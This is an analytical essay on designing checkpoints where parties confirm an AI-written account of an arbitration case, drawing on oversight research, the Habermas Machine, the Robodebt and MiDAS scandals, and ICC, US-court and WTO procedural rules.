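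One group of workers just clicked "Proceed" before giving a final assessment. A second group first had to identify an assumption behind at least one step, a third had to consider what would happen if the most important step changed, and a fourth had to do both. The researchers then checked whether each worker's written feedback mentioned the planted error.

Workers who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant. The abstract describes the assumptions question as the most effective at reducing overreliance, but workers who answered it did not accept faulty work significantly less often than those given the plain button.

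A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between workers and tasks, seems to favor the button, with the assumptions group having less than half the button group's odds of giving accurate feedback. But it also shows the faulty tasks as easier than the sound ones, the opposite of the raw results, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If they did, it favors the assumptions question. For now, the experiment shows that the choice of question matters, but not that a required question works better than a button.

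Workers also rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering only one, although it didn't make them significantly more accurate. Asking parties which format they prefer would therefore be a poor way to choose one.

The questions in this experiment had no right answers, so workers could respond without finding a fault. A question about the owner's evidence can require more checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because their generic checks could not expose them. Asking the owner "Is this account accurate?" invites a generic check, while asking where the account lists their best proof of the leak directs them to the right page.

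Choosing the question is difficult because the platform doesn't know that the photograph is under the wrong heading. It would have to ask each side for its best evidence on every disputed issue, and with ten issues the parties could click through the questions without checking.

### Read-back and restatement

Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions so that the controllers can catch misunderstandings, a practice called read-back. At a party-confirmation checkpoint, the AI's account is a kind of read-back, and the party checks it for changes. Like a controller, the party may overlook its own mistake if the AI repeats it accurately.

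In the 1990s, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, published an analysis of 8,444 controller messages from 49 hours of control tower recordings. Fewer than 1% led to communication errors. *Excess Words, Partial Readbacks Score High in Analysis of Pilot-ATC Communication Errors* (Koenig, 1997) reports another FAA analysis in which about half of all communications contained an error. That count appears to include superfluous words and incomplete read-backs. Neither figure shows what share of misheard instructions controllers catch, because errors could be rare if pilots seldom mishear instructions or if controllers correct the mistakes when they do.

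Hospitals use read-back too, for example when a laboratory phones a doctor with a dangerously abnormal result. The 92 surgical staff surveyed in *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* tended to agree that read-backs reduce errors, but also that finding time for them is a barrier. In *Critical values notification*, a 2015 survey of Nigerian laboratories, only 9 of the 38 that phoned such results required a read-back. Neither survey measured how many mistakes the practice catches.

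Even a high catch rate in aviation might not carry over to party confirmation, because a controller hears a few words back within seconds, while a party may receive a narrative of many pages weeks after filing. A platform could come closer to aviation practice by showing a short summary of each document as soon as the party uploads it.

The party can also write its own version before seeing the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews experiments with similar designs, in which people committed to a judgment before they saw an AI's recommendation or had to wait for information. In one-off decisions, these designs reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. But three designs of this kind failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly those less inclined toward effortful thinking.

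Those participants were forming an opinion about someone else, whereas the owner already knows what the photograph shows. A restatement would mainly record that knowledge for later comparison. In the choice blindness experiments, people missed altered answers when they could no longer see the originals. If the owner had written "photograph: shows water under the new flashing" when uploading it, the platform could display that note beside the AI's heading, "Did the roofer finish the job?", and the owner would be much more likely to notice the mismatch.

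A one-line note for each exhibit would take less time than a full restatement and would record the facts while they were fresh. But it would not help an owner who doesn't know that a fair chance to repair could matter legally, because the owner's notes would leave that issue out too. Parties might also fill the notes with argument, and an opponent might treat an incomplete set as everything the owner had to prove.

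A second AI system could instead write a rival account. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. If AI systems' mistakes differ as much when they write accounts, comparing two accounts would expose many errors. It would not expose an omission that both shared, and their agreement might make the omission look deliberate.

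A participant in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues complained that an agent's citations force reviewers to follow the path the agent took. A second account would offer another path, but it would also double the reading. Each party would have a reason to endorse whichever account helped it, so the arbitrator would learn more from the parties' explanations than from their choices.

### Plans that look right

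Experiments on plan review come closest to testing a checkpoint, because participants examine an AI's understanding of a task before the AI acts on it. Unlike parties, these reviewers have no opponent.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online workers used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some workers could edit the plan, some could correct each action as it happened, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws.

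One flawed plan merged two currency transactions into one step, much like the roofer's merged invoices, so the assistant carried out only one of them. None of the workers who had to use the plan unchanged got the right result, and only 10–13% of those who could edit it did. Editing left another flawed plan about as bad as before and made the third slightly worse.

Workers' edits also lowered the average quality of all three plans that had been good, and on an alarm-setting task the share of correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. On a trip-planning task, where the assistant tended to choose an unsuitable itinerary, correcting individual actions raised correct results from 3–6% to 22–23%. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement significantly improved the outcome.

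Involvement also did not make people's trust more accurate. Among workers who could not edit the plans, 79–97% trusted each flawed one, and being able to edit made no significant difference. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The workers had little reason to persist, since they earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result, and they had no personal knowledge of the tasks. Parties have more reason to persist and more personal knowledge. But as AI models improve, there are also fewer mistakes to fix and more correct text to spoil, so a checkpoint should not push parties to make changes just to prove they have read the account.

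Felder and colleagues tested their own tool, Waypoint, in a smaller trial with newer models. Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan in the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and another in Waypoint, which marked the agent's assumptions and let developers comment on particular passages.

| Measure | Ordinary planning mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
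| Corrections or additions to what the software must do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Requests about how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The developers made more substantive comments with the new tool, but they scored no better on a quiz about the plan and its code. Seven of the 32 sessions produced no comments or requests. Agents then carried out every approved plan, and all the resulting programs passed the researchers' tests. But 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan also passed, so the tests were too easy to show whether the longer review improved the software. Developers became more willing to proceed, but that may be as much because the tool was more pleasant to use as because the plan was better.

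A party-confirmation checkpoint could let parties comment on individual entries in the account. For example, an owner who can click on the entry for a photograph and write "this proves the leak" has less to explain than one who gets only an empty feedback box at the end. The arbitrator can also see exactly which part of the account the objection concerns.

### Mistakes planted on purpose

People are more likely to miss faults when faults are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects and decided sooner that there was no target.

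Many airports try to counter this with threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this gives screeners more threats to find and frequent feedback on how well they detect them. It also lets airports measure screeners' performance, since someone knows where each planted threat is.

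An arbitration service could test its human arbitrators in a similar way, by planting a mistake in a draft award and removing it before anyone signs. This would measure how often arbitrators catch mistakes, which an approval rate doesn't, but only for the kinds of mistake the service planted. For example, planting only invented facts would reveal little about how often arbitrators notice misfiled photographs.

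Planting errors in an account that the parties read is much harder to defend. Suppose the service secretly changed the owner's $15,000 counterclaim to $5,000. The owner might miss the change and settle for too little before anyone revealed it, or catch it and pay a lawyer to object. Accepting a false version can also change what people later report, as it did in the kidnapping experiment. A service that admitted planting errors would also struggle to convince a losing party that the other mistakes in its account were accidental.

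Warning the parties that the account contains a deliberate mistake would be more honest, but they might stop reading once they found it. A practice account of an invented dispute seems safer. It would take each party perhaps ten minutes, and it could teach them what a misfiled exhibit looks like and give the service a rough idea of how often parties catch errors. They might catch errors at a different rate in real accounts, because they would have no memories of the invented dispute and no money at stake in it. The service could measure errors in real accounts by paying independent reviewers to compare a sample with the case files after the cases closed.

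### A few large checkpoints or many small ones

Checking early can save work because later steps build on earlier ones. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting ten steps right in a row (0.9¹⁰). *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for placing checkpoints that compares the time people spend checking with the time they would later spend finding an error and waiting for the agent to redo the work.

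In a test of checkpoints, 48 people from a university community supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checkpoints along the way cut the average task time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end. The reduction was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but tasks took 4.5% longer when the error came late. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because people had fewer steps to consider.

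The model assumes that people recognise an error whenever they check, and participants had good reason to be alert, because six of their seven trials contained one. For a real checkpoint, the catch rate has to enter the calculation:

**expected time saved = chance of a mistake so far × catch rate × later work avoided − time spent checking**

Suppose the account has a 20% chance of containing a serious mistake, and correcting it now avoids five hours of later work. If the parties catch every mistake, the checkpoint avoids an hour of work on average, so it saves time as long as checking takes less than an hour. If they catch one in seven, about the rate at which the Claude Code testers refused dangerous commands, it avoids less than nine minutes. A service may still want the checkpoint, because a wrong award is much worse than lost time, but it would do better to help the parties catch more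 mistakes than to add checkpoints.

Adding checkpoints may lead people to catch a smaller share of mistakes. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people planning work with AI agents checked less thoroughly as they tired. They rated their trust at 5.5 out of 7 during the task, compared with 3.6 for language models in general beforehand. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which appear more frequently. Zhou and colleagues' model treats everything before a confirmed step as correct. If an arbitrator did the same, each extra confirmation would be another chance to certify a mistake. Extra checkpoints also prolong a dispute. If each one gave the parties ten business days to respond, three more would add six weeks.

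Some evidence supports involving people often. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that taking part in an agent's work step by step affected both the results and how well 16 users understood the task. But those users worked alongside the agent, whereas parties return to the case only when the platform prompts them.

For a case like the roofer's, the research supports one substantial checkpoint after the AI has listed the issues and matched the evidence to them, but before it analyses anything. The AI Arbitrator asks for feedback at about this point, though the parties may not see how it has matched the evidence.

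Later requests could be much narrower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends deciding where to require human decisions based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. By that standard, an arbitrator who adds an issue that could decide a binding award should ask both sides about it, even if they have already confirmed everything else. One question, such as "Did the owner give the roofer a chance to repair the flashing, and which documents show it?", would take the owner a few minutes and would not reopen the rest of the account.

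## What happens when a party objects or does not answer

A checkpoint needs a response rule, which sets what happens after a party agrees, objects or says nothing. Even a well-designed question achieves little if a mistake stays in the account after someone points it out.

When a party confirms the account, the rule has to define what the party has agreed to. If the roofer confirms a line reading "The owner's tenant says the crew left at noon", the roofer may mean only that the tenant says so. An arbitrator could later read that as an admission that the crew did leave at noon. A safe rule treats confirmation as agreement that the account reports the papers correctly, not that the papers are true. It also requires a record of which parts each party confirmed, since an owner who checked the counterclaim may never have looked at the invoices.

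### Four ways to handle an objection

The quickest option is for the AI to rewrite the account, which suits mistakes that it can correct from the file. If the roofer writes that there are two $9,000 invoices, the AI can find both and change the total to $40,000. But a rewrite can introduce new mistakes, and the record may show that the owner confirmed a text that has since changed. So the system should show both parties exactly what changed and let them object.

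The platform can instead attach the comment for the human reviewer, as the AI Arbitrator does. The reviewer then sees the party's own words, and the correction can't damage the rest of the account. But the original mistake stays in the text, and the AI may base its analysis on it.

A third possibility is to let the opponent reply. If each side has ten business days, one objection and one reply can take four weeks. That is too long to wait over a misspelt name, but worthwhile for anything that could change the result, because the opponent is the person most likely to expose a false correction. If the roofer denies having refused to come back, the owner can point to the email.

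Finally, the account can show the point as disputed and include both versions. This takes little effort, but a party could dispute every line until the account was useless. To discourage this, the rule could require each objector to name a document, or a fact they know first-hand, and the issue it affects.

The AI can address some objections without deciding which party is right. For example, if the roofer objects that the AI moved the photograph of the leak from one heading to another, the AI can list it under both headings in the evidence map.

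### When two corrections conflict

Suppose the account states as fact that the crew left at noon on the last day. The roofer corrects this to five o'clock. The owner, relying on the tenant, changes it back. If the AI accepts each correction as it arrives, the account will end up with the time given by whichever party wrote last.

When the parties disagree about a fact, it is better for the AI to record both accounts than to look for wording that neither side would reject. In a roofing dispute, for example, the entry could read: "The owner's tenant reports that the crew left at noon. The roofer says they stayed until five. Neither side has filed a time sheet. The departure time bears on whether the crew finished the flashing." Both parties could confirm "The crew worked on the last day," but that sentence hides the disagreement that the arbitrator has to resolve.

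Choosing between noon and five is a finding of fact, so an AI that picks one while editing the account has decided part of the case without giving reasons. If the AI records the dispute instead, both sides can also see what evidence would help, and the roofer may look for the time sheet.

Researchers who study public deliberation call this kind of agreement a "meta-consensus". Flechtner (2026) explains in *The Deliberative Deficit* that people in a meta-consensus can disagree sharply about what to do while sharing an understanding of why they disagree. A party-confirmation checkpoint needs something similar. The roofer and the owner don't have to agree about the leak, but they should be able to agree on what they are arguing about.

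### The Habermas Machine

The best test of how objections affect an AI-written text comes from political discussion. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write statements that people with different opinions could all endorse. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 British adults, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Unlike parties to a dispute, these participants checked a summary of opinions and had no claim that depended on its wording.

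Most groups had five members. Each member spent five minutes privately writing an opinion, which averaged 65 words. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election among the drafts. Members then ranked the drafts it selected and wrote private critiques of the winner. The system revised the statement, members ranked the new versions, and each member finally chose between the best original and the best revision. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

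In three experiments with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement 64–68% of the time. To test whether they preferred it only because it came later and they had worked on it, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, one of which never received the critiques. People ranked the statements that drew on their critiques higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length, so the critiques did improve the statements in the view of the people who wrote them.

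The revision also gave minority opinions more weight. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appealed to the majority, which prompted the minority to object. Extra weight for dissenters may be welcome in a political discussion, but in a dispute, revising the text to favor whoever objects gives both sides a reason to object to everything. It also disadvantages a party who comments only on real mistakes.

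Approval is also weak evidence that a statement is accurate. In a separate experiment, one member of each of 75 groups acted as a mediator and wrote a rival statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, although the mediators were amateurs and received no critiques. But 155 outside raters found no significant difference in whether the two kinds of statement fairly summarised the opinions or included the minority's view, both of which an account of a case must do. The machine also doesn't check facts, so it can repeat a participant's false claim in a statement that everyone likes.

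Discussion through the machine brought people's views closer together. The larger side's lead over the smaller grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one experiment the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge. In two-thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. That is a good result for a citizens' assembly, but it would be worrying if the roofer came to prefer the AI's version of events to the one in the original claim.

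Flechtner argues that the rankings cannot distinguish real common ground from a framing that everyone finds acceptable enough. The machine's design makes this a serious objection. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election raised endorsement more than any other component, so the statements did well largely because the system chose the wording it predicted people would like. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related criticism by Volpe, who argues that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition of good discussion, not its goal.

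Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object to the voting rule because it can let a slight majority override everyone else. If the machine drafted 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insulted a minority, a slight majority who preferred the insult would make it win. They propose letting any group block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. A group with 30% of the participants would have to prefer 70% of the alternatives, and a larger group could block a statement by preferring a smaller share.

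The proposal protects minorities in a political discussion but would not work for disputed facts. With two parties, each could block any statement that it ranked below more than half of the others. If the roofer and the owner ranked every departure time between noon and five in opposite orders, the only time left unblocked would be half past two, which neither of them believes is correct.

Tessler and colleagues repeated their main findings with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. There seems to be no independent replication with human participants. Chooi and colleagues compared voting rules using preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people, so their results don't show how real groups would respond.

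### Robodebt

Under the response rule in Australia's Robodebt scheme, people could be given a debt whether they stayed silent or agreed. The scheme ran from 2015 to late 2019 and used fixed rules, not a language model, to look for people who had under-reported their income while receiving benefits. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight to Centrelink, the government's welfare service, with the annual pay employers had reported to the tax office.

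Before the scheme, officials investigated about 20,000 of these mismatches a year and could require employers to supply pay records. Under the new system, the department expected about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17 and left recipients to find the evidence themselves. These figures come from *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government.

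Recipients first got a letter about the mismatch, which asked them to "confirm" their income information online. Until January 2017, the letter did not give the number of the helpline for these cases or explain that people could ask for more time or an officer's help. It also did not clearly explain that accepting the tax office's figure could increase a debt.

The most important omission concerned averaging. If a person did not respond, or accepted the annual figure without entering their pay for each fortnight, the system spread the total evenly over the period of employment on the tax record. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. If the tax record showed employment for the whole year, the system would attribute A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those on benefits, and the person would appear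 to have hidden A$13,000.

Mr S, a casual security guard whose shifts changed every fortnight, told the Ombudsman that he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. On 22 October 2016, when asked about his annual pay, he confirmed the tax office's figure because it was correct. The system used that annual figure to calculate his pay in each fortnight, and a letter the next day said that he owed A$3,777.43.

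The Ombudsman's report gives the original and reassessed debts of several people who complained.

| Recipient | First response | Original debt | Debt after reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms G | None by the deadline | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 |
| Ms B | None; letters went to her parents' address while she was overseas | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 |
| Ms H | None | A$5,874.53 | A$0 |
| Ms D | Accepted the tax office's figures | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 |
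| Mr S | Confirmed the tax office's figure | A$3,777.43 | A$0 |
| Ms C | Agreed with the annual totals | A$4,386.09 | A$507.55 |

Together these debts fell from about A$20,600 to A$1,700. People who complain are more likely than others to have large errors, so the drop does not show how wrong the average debt was. The department could not say either, because it had never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low. The table does show that people who cooperated could end up no better off than people who never answered. Ms D had payslips and a diary of her hours but could not work out how to enter them, and she found that the system asked her to confirm only her employers and annual pay.

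People had roughly three weeks to respond. The letters to Ms G about the mismatch and the debt were dated 29 September and 24 October 2016. Both went to an online account that she said she had set up only for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. She told the department that she saw the debt notice a few days before giving birth. On 2 December, the department passed the debt to a collection agency. People who did not respond could also be charged a 10% recovery fee. The law exempted those with a reasonable excuse, but the earliest letters did not mention this.

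The department improved the letters in early 2017. It asked people to "confirm or update" their income, sent the first letter and a reminder by registered post, and tried to phone people who did not finish the online process. These changes helped people notice the request and understand they could correct the figure. But the system still averaged the income of people who did not respond, and one later version was called "Employment Income Confirmation", according to Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink.

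The Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. That is a weak test when the system lacks the information it requested. The conclusion also deserves caution because an official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The same report says that a royal commission, a public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the averaging broke social security law and often gave wrong results.

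The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). In 2019 the government's lawyer advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful, and the government then cancelled the affected debts and promised to repay the money.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and treated silence as a sign of fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) opened to claimants in October 2013. The agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible, according to Justia's summary of a federal appeal over the system, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc., No. 21-1407 (6th Cir. 2023)*.

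When the software flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a fact-finding questionnaire to return within ten days. According to the court's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the software then followed a logic tree that led to a finding of fraud if the claimant didn't return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers. The claimant then received a notice of the finding and of the right to appeal. A claimant could therefore be found to have committed fraud after misunderstanding a question or never seeing the questionnaire.

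Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin who worked part-time and had to report her pay every week. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she divided each payment in half, much as Robodebt averaged other people's pay. The employer's weekly figures were different, and MiDAS issued a fraud finding against her without human review. It took her a year and a half to win her case, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

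A useful account would have shown the two sets of weekly figures side by side and included a question about why they differed. Martin could have explained the difference in one sentence. Without the figures, even a claimant who answers on time has to guess what the agency thinks is wrong.

Over about two years, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency made tens of thousands of false fraud accusations. It took money from people's wages and tax refunds, and some of them went bankrupt or lost their homes. In a 2017 agreement, the agency agreed to send fraud findings by mail as well as email, keep making its forms clearer, and delay collection while an appeal was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that a divided federal appeals court sharply criticised the system in 2023 but ruled that the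 agency's leaders should not have to face a jury.

The following January, a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The settlement averaged less than $7,000 per person and came about a decade after the system began accusing people.

### A safer rule for silence

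An agency can learn little about the facts from silence. People may miss a notice because they have moved, are ill or have stopped checking an old account, whether or not they have committed fraud. Guilty people may ignore questionnaires more often than innocent people, but an agency would need evidence of that before relying on silence, and the difference would have to be large to justify an accusation.

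A case can't stop whenever someone fails to answer, because a party could avoid losing by ignoring every message. The decision-maker can continue but mark the account as unconfirmed, and should still require evidence for each finding. If a roofer claims that a property owner owes $40,000 and the owner never replies, the roofer should still have to prove the debt. A benefits agency that lacks pay records should use its own powers to get them before it uses an estimate.

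The request should explain what will happen if the person doesn't answer and how the system will use any answer they give. In Robodebt, it would have helped to say, "If you confirm this annual figure without entering your pay for each fortnight, we will assume that you earned the same amount every fortnight." Before imposing a serious penalty, the agency should also try to reach the person another way, because a second email won't help if they no longer use the account.

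### Legal rights to respond

Most legal rights to comment on an automated decision do not guarantee a chance to respond before the decision is made. The table shows the law as of December 2026 and includes only some of the relevant American state laws.

| Law | What the person gets | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22(3) | Human intervention and a chance to give their view and contest the decision | Contesting comes after; no set time for giving a view | In force |
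| UK: GDPR Articles 22A–22D | Information about the decision, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest it | Mainly after | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| US: Fair Credit Reporting Act, for employment | A copy of the background report and a summary of rights | Before the employer acts on the report | In force |
| Minnesota: Consumer Data Privacy Act | Reasons, a look at the data, and a new evaluation if the data was wrong | After | In force since July 2025 |
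| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189 | Correction of inaccurate data and human review | After an adverse outcome | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

Article 22(3) covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and that the organisation justifies by a contract or the person's explicit consent. The person's right to "express his or her point of view" could in principle apply before the decision. But the article does not require the organisation to show the person an account of the case first, so the person may have little to comment on.

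Britain's new articles replaced a general ban, which had narrow exceptions, with permission subject to safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains. They do not apply to earlier decisions. Ministers can add safeguards by regulation, so they could probably require a confirmation step for some decisions without a new Act. Separate rules on data protection complaints took effect on 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

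The American rule on background checks comes closest to a party-confirmation checkpoint. Before an employer rejects an applicant because of a background report, it must give the applicant a copy. An applicant whose report lists a stranger's conviction can then object while the job is still open. But the employer does not have to explain how it interpreted the report, or wait for the reporting agency to finish investigating the mistake. The law sets no exact waiting period, though many employers allow five business days. The rule covers only employment, so a lender that refuses a loan because of a credit report does not have to tell the applicant until afterwards.

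Colorado's broad definition of an adverse outcome includes decisions that materially reduce someone's access to an opportunity or service, or leave them with a materially worse price, pay or other term, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). A borrower who gets a loan at a materially worse interest rate could therefore use these rights. Skadden adds that the January start depends on the state's attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time. It also depends on the lawsuit by x.AI.

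A right that arises after a decision protects a person better if the decision has no effect while they use it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that staff should not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows recovery. Under such a rule, Ms G could have looked for her payslips without a debt collector asking for the money.

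## How a confirmed account limits the later decision

The two kinds of framing lock-in, by rule and by habit of mind, need different remedies because a service can quickly rewrite a rule but can't make an arbitrator think of another way to read the case.

### Terms of reference

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) administers business arbitrations around the world. Until recently, its arbitrators had to begin by writing terms of reference, a document much like an AI's account of the case. Under the old rules, which ICC (2026) has published beside the new ones, the arbitrators drafted the terms from the parties' latest papers, summarised each side's claims and their amounts, and usually listed the issues to decide. The parties and the arbitrators then signed the document. If a party refused, the ICC's supervisory body could approve the text instead, and the case went ahead.

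After that, a party could not add a claim outside the terms unless the arbitrators allowed it after considering the nature of the claim, the stage of the case and any other relevant circumstances. The rule restricted only new claims. It did not forbid new evidence or arguments about an existing claim, or bind the arbitrators to their own list of issues.

The ICC Terms of Reference began as a way around French law, which between the world wars let people send only existing disputes to arbitration. As Paoletti (2019) explains in *Summaries and Issues in the ICC Terms of Reference*, the terms turned a general promise to arbitrate future disputes into an agreement to arbitrate a present one.

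The ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), which apply to cases begun since 1 June 2026, no longer require terms of reference. Arbitrators may still write them, but probably few will. Salomon (2026), the president of the ICC's supervisory body, reports in *New ICC Rules of Arbitration enhance efficiency, clarity and usability* that arbitrators wrote them in fewer than 25 of more than 1,000 cases under the ICC's expedited procedure, where they were already optional. Many users thought terms of reference took more work than they were worth, according to *The 2026 ICC Arbitration Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

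The bar on new claims remains in place without the document. It now applies after the first case management conference, which the arbitrators must normally hold within 30 days of receiving the file. *The ICC Introduces Its 2026 Arbitration Rules*, by the law firm King & Spalding, predicts that this cut-off will become a key factor in judging whether arbitrators have stayed within the scope of the dispute.

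The ICC kept the deadline and dropped the agreed description, which is some evidence against party-confirmation checkpoints. But an AI can write a first draft for almost nothing, whereas arbitrators charge for their time. The cost of having the parties' lawyers read the draft won't fall nearly as much.

### The final pretrial order

American federal courts fix the issues much later in a case. Shortly before trial, the judge may hold a final conference and issue an order setting out the trial plan. The parties often supply its contents, including the claims and defences they will argue and the witnesses and exhibits they will use. Under the federal rule, reproduced in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 16*, the judge may then change the order "only to prevent manifest injustice". The party that wants the change must prove the injustice, as the District of Kansas, a federal trial court, told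 a company that had argued for an easier test.

A party that changes its mind can lose a lot of money under the test. In *Monfore v. Phillips*, a patient did not learn for a year that medical tests had shown probable throat cancer, and his widow sued several defendants. For twenty months they all denied that anyone had been negligent. Two weeks before trial, some of them settled. Phillips, a doctor who had not settled, asked to change the order so that he could blame them. The trial judge refused, and the jury found him liable for a little over $1 million. Gorsuch (2015), then an appeals judge, upheld the refusal because the widow had prepared to face a united defence and a late settlement by one of several defendants is foreseeable.

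Another judge, Moritz, agreed with the result but thought it a very close call. She went through four factors that the court usually considers:

- whether the change would surprise or harm the other side
- whether anything could cure that harm
- how much the change would disrupt the trial
- whether the party asking for it had acted in bad faith

Phillips mainly wanted to question the widow's own expert, whose report she already had. Moritz thought the trial judge could just as easily have said yes.

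In an earlier case, the same appeals court did overturn a refusal, giving a company a new trial on punitive damages. The company's request was late, but the trial had not begun, the company had not acted in bad faith, and a short postponement would have cured any harm, according to LexPlug's *Davey v. Lockheed Martin Corp*.

Listing a document in the order doesn't necessarily preserve the claim it supports. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, agreed that a woman had lost her false arrest claim because the order did not clearly include it, although she argued that the exhibits listed there showed what she intended. The owner in the roofing dispute could face the same problem, because the evidence map lists the photograph of the leak under a heading that doesn't make its purpose clear.

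### Notice, finality and cost

The strongest reason to fix the issues in advance is that it gives the parties notice of what they must address. A roofer who knows that the dispute is about the flashing can look for the sealant invoice and need not prove that the shingles were sound. Gorsuch adds that a final order makes lawyers drop claims they were never going to argue.

Agreeing on the issues can also save work. Paoletti describes an Australian court that asked the parties for a list of yes-or-no questions in logical order, which made them abandon weak arguments and showed which questions might not need an answer. In the roofing dispute, an arbitrator who finds that the roofer's work did not cause the leaks need not decide whether the owner gave the roofer a fair chance to repair them.

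An award's finality matters most when the losing party refuses to pay. Under the New York Convention, an international treaty, a court may refuse to enforce an award that decides something the parties never submitted to arbitration. Paoletti points out that a signed list of issues makes it much harder for the losing party to object on that ground.

However, people asked to define the issues early may not know enough to do so. Phillips chose his defence after twenty months of motions and evidence-gathering. The parties to an AI Arbitrator case comment on the narrative after a few weeks of written exchanges, so a test that is fair at the end of a long lawsuit may be much too harsh for them.

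A strict rule could also make the account worse. If a party can never add an issue later, a careful lawyer will list every issue that might conceivably matter, and the arbitrator will get the sprawling document the rule was meant to prevent.

Paoletti concedes that a list can become a straitjacket if the arbitrators misunderstand the issues, but argues that the fault would then lie with the arbitrators, not the rules. That argument is weaker when an AI writes the list. A checkpoint exists because the AI may have misunderstood the case, so its designers need to account for misunderstandings in the rules.

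### Interim review at the World Trade Organization

World Trade Organization panels let the governments in a dispute comment twice before the final report, according to *Dispute Settlement*, a training course from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body. Governments first have two weeks to comment on the panel's draft of the facts and arguments. Two to four weeks after that deadline, the panel sends them an interim report that adds its findings and conclusions. They usually have a week to ask for changes, and the final report must discuss the arguments they make.

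According to an UNCTAD course, comments on the interim report frequently led panels to correct technical errors or unclear drafting, but panels "seldom" changed their conclusions substantively. The course gives no count, and its figures on disputes stop at 2001. A later dispute involving the United States, the European Union, Mexico and China looks similar. The WTO panel sent out its interim reports on 18 February 2011. All four parties asked for changes two weeks later and commented on one another's requests two weeks after that. Their requests included some editorial and linguistic changes, and nobody asked for a meeting.

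The panels may have been right most of the time, or they may have been reluctant to abandon conclusions they had already written down. Another explanation, from UNCTAD, is that governments sometimes raised only minor factual points and saved their legal arguments for an appeal. Hudec's *New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure* (1999), a review of the system's first three years, considers the same tactic but finds that governments did not seem to be using it.

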